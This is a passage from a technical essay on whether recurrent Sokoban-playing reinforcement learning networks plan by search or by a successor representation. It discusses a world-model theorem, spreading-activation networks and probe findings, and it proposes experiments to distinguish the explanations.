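- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from every state to every other state.
- The agent sees the whole state, and its choices are not random.
- For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate every one-step transition probability P(s′ | s, a). For n above 1, the error is at most

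√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and the agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,001.

The proof uses bets offered to the agent. Suppose a door leads the rat to box A 70% of the time, and the experimenter always carries the rat back afterwards. The rat can meet its goal in two ways: go left first and then reach A on at most k of its next ten tries, or go right first and then reach A on more than k of them. With k = 6, the first option succeeds 35% of the time and the second 65%, so a capable rat goes right. With k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it goes left. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 0.7. A rat whose chance of success may be up to 10% below the best possible would still have to switch at the same point.

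Richens and colleagues also proved that no such estimate is possible for an agent that only has to succeed at its next step. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the method works somewhat beyond the theorem's conditions. The average error still shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

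*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half. Another result in the paper needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

The extension to random choices matters here because the Sokoban networks output a probability for each move. But Sokoban breaks another of the theorem's conditions, that every position can be reached from every other. A box in a corner stays there, and moves never change a level's walls. The networks also had only one kind of goal, to put every box on a target. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that the networks learned how moves change the board, but doesn't prove it.

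The theorem also does not favour a successor representation over other kinds of knowledge. It yields a one-step model of every action, which is more than a table M for one policy contains. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge lookup table with a good action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

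### A new layout in every level

Even if a network learned a successor representation, this would explain its planning only if the representation could produce the network's behaviour. A stored successor representation lets an agent adjust when rewards change, but not when transitions between distant states change, and often not when the new rewards call for a different policy. Every Sokoban level has a new layout of walls, so no row of the successor matrix stored during training would apply to it.

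Storing M as a table would be infeasible even for a single level. With 40 open squares, the player and four boxes can be arranged in about 3.3 million ways, so the table would have about 11 trillion entries.

A network can handle new layouts without a table, because its weights can encode a procedure that computes a row of expected visits for any board, much as a successor-feature network computes predictions from an image. But M always describes the future under some policy, and it is unclear which policy that would be on a new board, where the network still has to find out which moves are good.

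If the rows describe the moves the network will make, it has to work out those moves first, so the rows don't explain how it found them. If they describe a simpler policy, such as random moves, they are a poor guide to a game where one bad push can lose the level.

### Computing a row by spreading activation

The Sokoban networks do better when they stand still first. Waiting doesn't change a stored row of the successor representation, so stored rows can't be the whole explanation. A recurrent network could instead compute its rows while it waits.

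Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, studied a network that does this. It has one unit for each state, and the connection from the unit for s to the unit for s′ has strength T(s, s′). At each update, the activity x changes to

x ← γJx + φ

where J contains the connections and φ is 1 for the present state and 0 for all others. Suppose the rat is at S and always goes left. The first update gives S an activity of 1. The second gives X 0.9, and the third gives A 0.81. The network has now computed the rat's row of M, and further updates don't change it. In a larger maze, each update would add one more step of looking ahead.

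The network learns its connections with a rule that uses only information available at each unit. When one unit is active just before another, the connection between them grows, and a second term shrinks it by the amount the network already predicted. The number γ is set separately, as the gain of the units, so the network can predict further ahead without further learning. With simple linear units, learning failed when the gain was above 0.6. Fang and colleagues avoided this by training at a gain of 0.4 and then raising it to 0.9 to read out the predictions. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* builds on the same recurrence by adding a model-free learner that separately estimates a policy and its values.

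Such a network improves with time in a way that looks like planning. In a simplified version of the blocked-corridor levels, pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns 1 but loses the level, while pushing it aside leads to a reward of 10 after 14 more steps. With γ = 0.97, pushing it aside is worth 6.5. But the network favours the losing push until activity has spread 14 steps, because the distant reward doesn't affect its choice before then. Activity spreads one step per update, so a six-step corridor would need only six updates.

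The finding that longer corridors need more extra time therefore fits spreading activation as well as it fits search.

Recent work also shows that networks often benefit from more computation, so this benefit is weak evidence for any one mechanism. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies with the same number of parameters perform better and can solve harder tasks when they use more computation. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared Sokoban networks that carry their activity over from one move to the next with networks that start afresh at every move. All of the networks made one pass through their layers per move.

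With a small computation budget per move, the best network with carried-over activity had four layers and beat the best one without it, which had eight. With a large budget, networks with carried-over activity gained little beyond two to four layers, while those without it were still improving at 16. Anokhin and colleagues read the player's planned movements from two networks with carried-over activity. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and both played about equally well. A shallow network can thus continue planning while it acts, whatever form the calculation takes.

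With spreading activation, predictions of states can still explain the effect of waiting, but the network then meets most of the usual definition of a model-based agent, because its connections hold one-step transitions and it looks ahead when it has to choose. In Sokoban, the transitions would have to come from the walls on the screen and from general knowledge of how boxes move.

### One policy or several routes

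When the route divides, spreading activation in Fang and colleagues' network splits between the branches according to T, so the network evaluates one policy. A search instead compares the branches and keeps the better one.

Suppose the 14-step corridor has forks, a wrong turn at any of them loses the level, and T gives both branches at each fork the same probability. Pushing the first box aside then has these values:

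| Forks on the route | Averaging over the branches | Taking the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.5 |

With three forks, averaging values the correct move at only 0.8, while the losing push is worth 1. More updates won't correct this, because 0.8 is the correct move's exact value under the policy, and updating only brings the estimate closer to it.

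The Sokoban network doesn't average in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box, and within about two moves the network settled on the one it represented slightly more strongly. A small bias toward "down" in its weights breaks such ties. Under a policy that chose both routes equally often, a successor representation would keep both at half strength for as long as the network ran.

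The two approaches can be combined, however. A network could use its expected visits for policy iteration, which would make the successor representation one part of a search. Piray and Daw's linear reinforcement learning also comes closer to search, because its average gives most of the weight to the best branch. With λ = 1 and no discounting or step costs, each fork would lower the value of a reward of 10 by only about 0.7, leaving 7.9 after three forks. Success on levels with many forks would therefore rule out a plain successor representation under an even policy, but not every method related to it.

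A better way to tell them apart is to look at how the network's earlier activity affects its final state. In the linear network, any difference in starting activity shrinks by a factor of γ at every update. With γ = 0.9, less than a tenth is left after 22 updates, so the network always settles on the same predictions for the same board and position. When routes suppress each other, the one established first can stay active.

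This may be why the network kept its longer route in two of the five levels in which Bush and colleagues opened a shortcut. They suggest that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching. A successor representation for an old policy could also miss the shortcut if that policy never went that way, so these results don't settle whether the network uses one.

### Decoded plans and expected visits

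The probes of Bush and colleagues read a direction for each square, or "never". This isn't the same quantity as a discounted number of visits, but the two are closely related. Suppose the agent will push a box to the right off three squares in a row, three, four and five steps from now, and will never push a box off a fourth square. Successor features could predict this with one feature per square for "a box leaves this square to the right":

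| What the network might store | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the plan | right | right | right | never |
| Expected pushes, γ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Expected pushes, γ = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Expected pushes, no discount | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a box leaves each square at most once, the undiscounted predictions contain the same information as the labels. A probe trained on the labels might succeed whether the network stores the labels or the predictions, so the probes' success does not show that the network lacks a successor representation.

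If the network used an ordinary discounted successor representation, its activity should fade along a route. Activity in the path channels is no weaker for longer routes, so an undiscounted successor representation would fit better. Taufeeque and colleagues also think the network probably estimates value by counting the active squares. Multiplying this count by the penalty per step would be close to how a successor representation computes value, which is to multiply expected visits by the reward per visit.

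The network also has short-term channels, which predict moves well up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels, which predict the later moves, up to the end of the level. Two discount factors could give a similar division. But when two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, the short-term channel for the second crossing usually became active only after the first box had left. A discounted prediction would have grown gradually as the second crossing approached.

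Other results suggest that the plans aren't forecasts of what will happen. Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no player. Boxes can't move without a player, so the expected number of pushes is zero everywhere. The network still drew routes from boxes to targets, though it later lost them in some levels. It had never seen such levels before, so a network trained to forecast might also get them wrong. But one would expect this result from a procedure that connects boxes to targets wherever it finds them. The network also made plans for levels with five or six boxes, after training only on levels with four.

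The early plans also support this view. A plan that sends two boxes to the same target is wrong as a forecast of the network's own behaviour, but it makes sense as an unfinished one. In the intervention experiments, changing the arrows often changed what the network did, which would not have happened if the arrows only forecast moves chosen elsewhere in the network.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

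Nobody seems to have tested these networks directly for a successor representation. The most direct test would be to train probes to predict the discounted number of future pushes off each square, at discounts such as 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. If the network stores a successor representation, one discount should fit clearly better than the others, and the decoded numbers should shrink along a route at the matching rate. Researchers would have to compare these probes with ones that read only the decoded arrows of a square and its neighbours, because a probe might reconstruct the timing from the plan.

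Another test would change only the rewards, by moving a target midway through a level and leaving the walls and boxes alone. Predictions for a fixed policy would stay the same, and only the values computed from them would change. If the arrows changed immediately, they couldn't be predictions for a fixed policy. They could still be predictions of whatever the network is now going to do, so the test should include levels with several forks on the new route.

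The effect of walls should be tested with a larger version of the experiment that Bush and colleagues ran on a few handmade levels. Researchers could take two copies of one network, show one a wall and then remove it, and show the other the open board from the start. Both copies would then stay still while viewing the same open board. If activation spreads linearly, their activity should become the same, but if routes compete, it should sometimes stay different.

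The table compares a plain successor representation for an even or otherwise fixed policy, either stored or computed on the spot, with a search that lets routes compete:

| Test | Stored rows | Rows from spreading activation | Competing routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before moving | No benefit | Benefit, later for longer routes | Benefit, later for longer routes |
| Add forks, same route length | More errors, and waiting doesn't help | More errors, and waiting doesn't help beyond the route's length | Waiting helps |
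| Move a target partway | Predictions stay, values change | Predictions stay, values change | Plan changes |
| Add or remove a wall partway | Predictions stay | Predictions settle on the new board | Plan changes, but an old route may survive |
| Decode visits at several discounts | One discount fits, and predictions fade with distance | One discount fits, and predictions fade with distance | No regular fading |

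Most of these tests wouldn't require new training, because the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed is open source and could be probed and run on altered levels as it is. A stricter test of reward changes would require training on levels where targets give different rewards and the board shows each target's reward.
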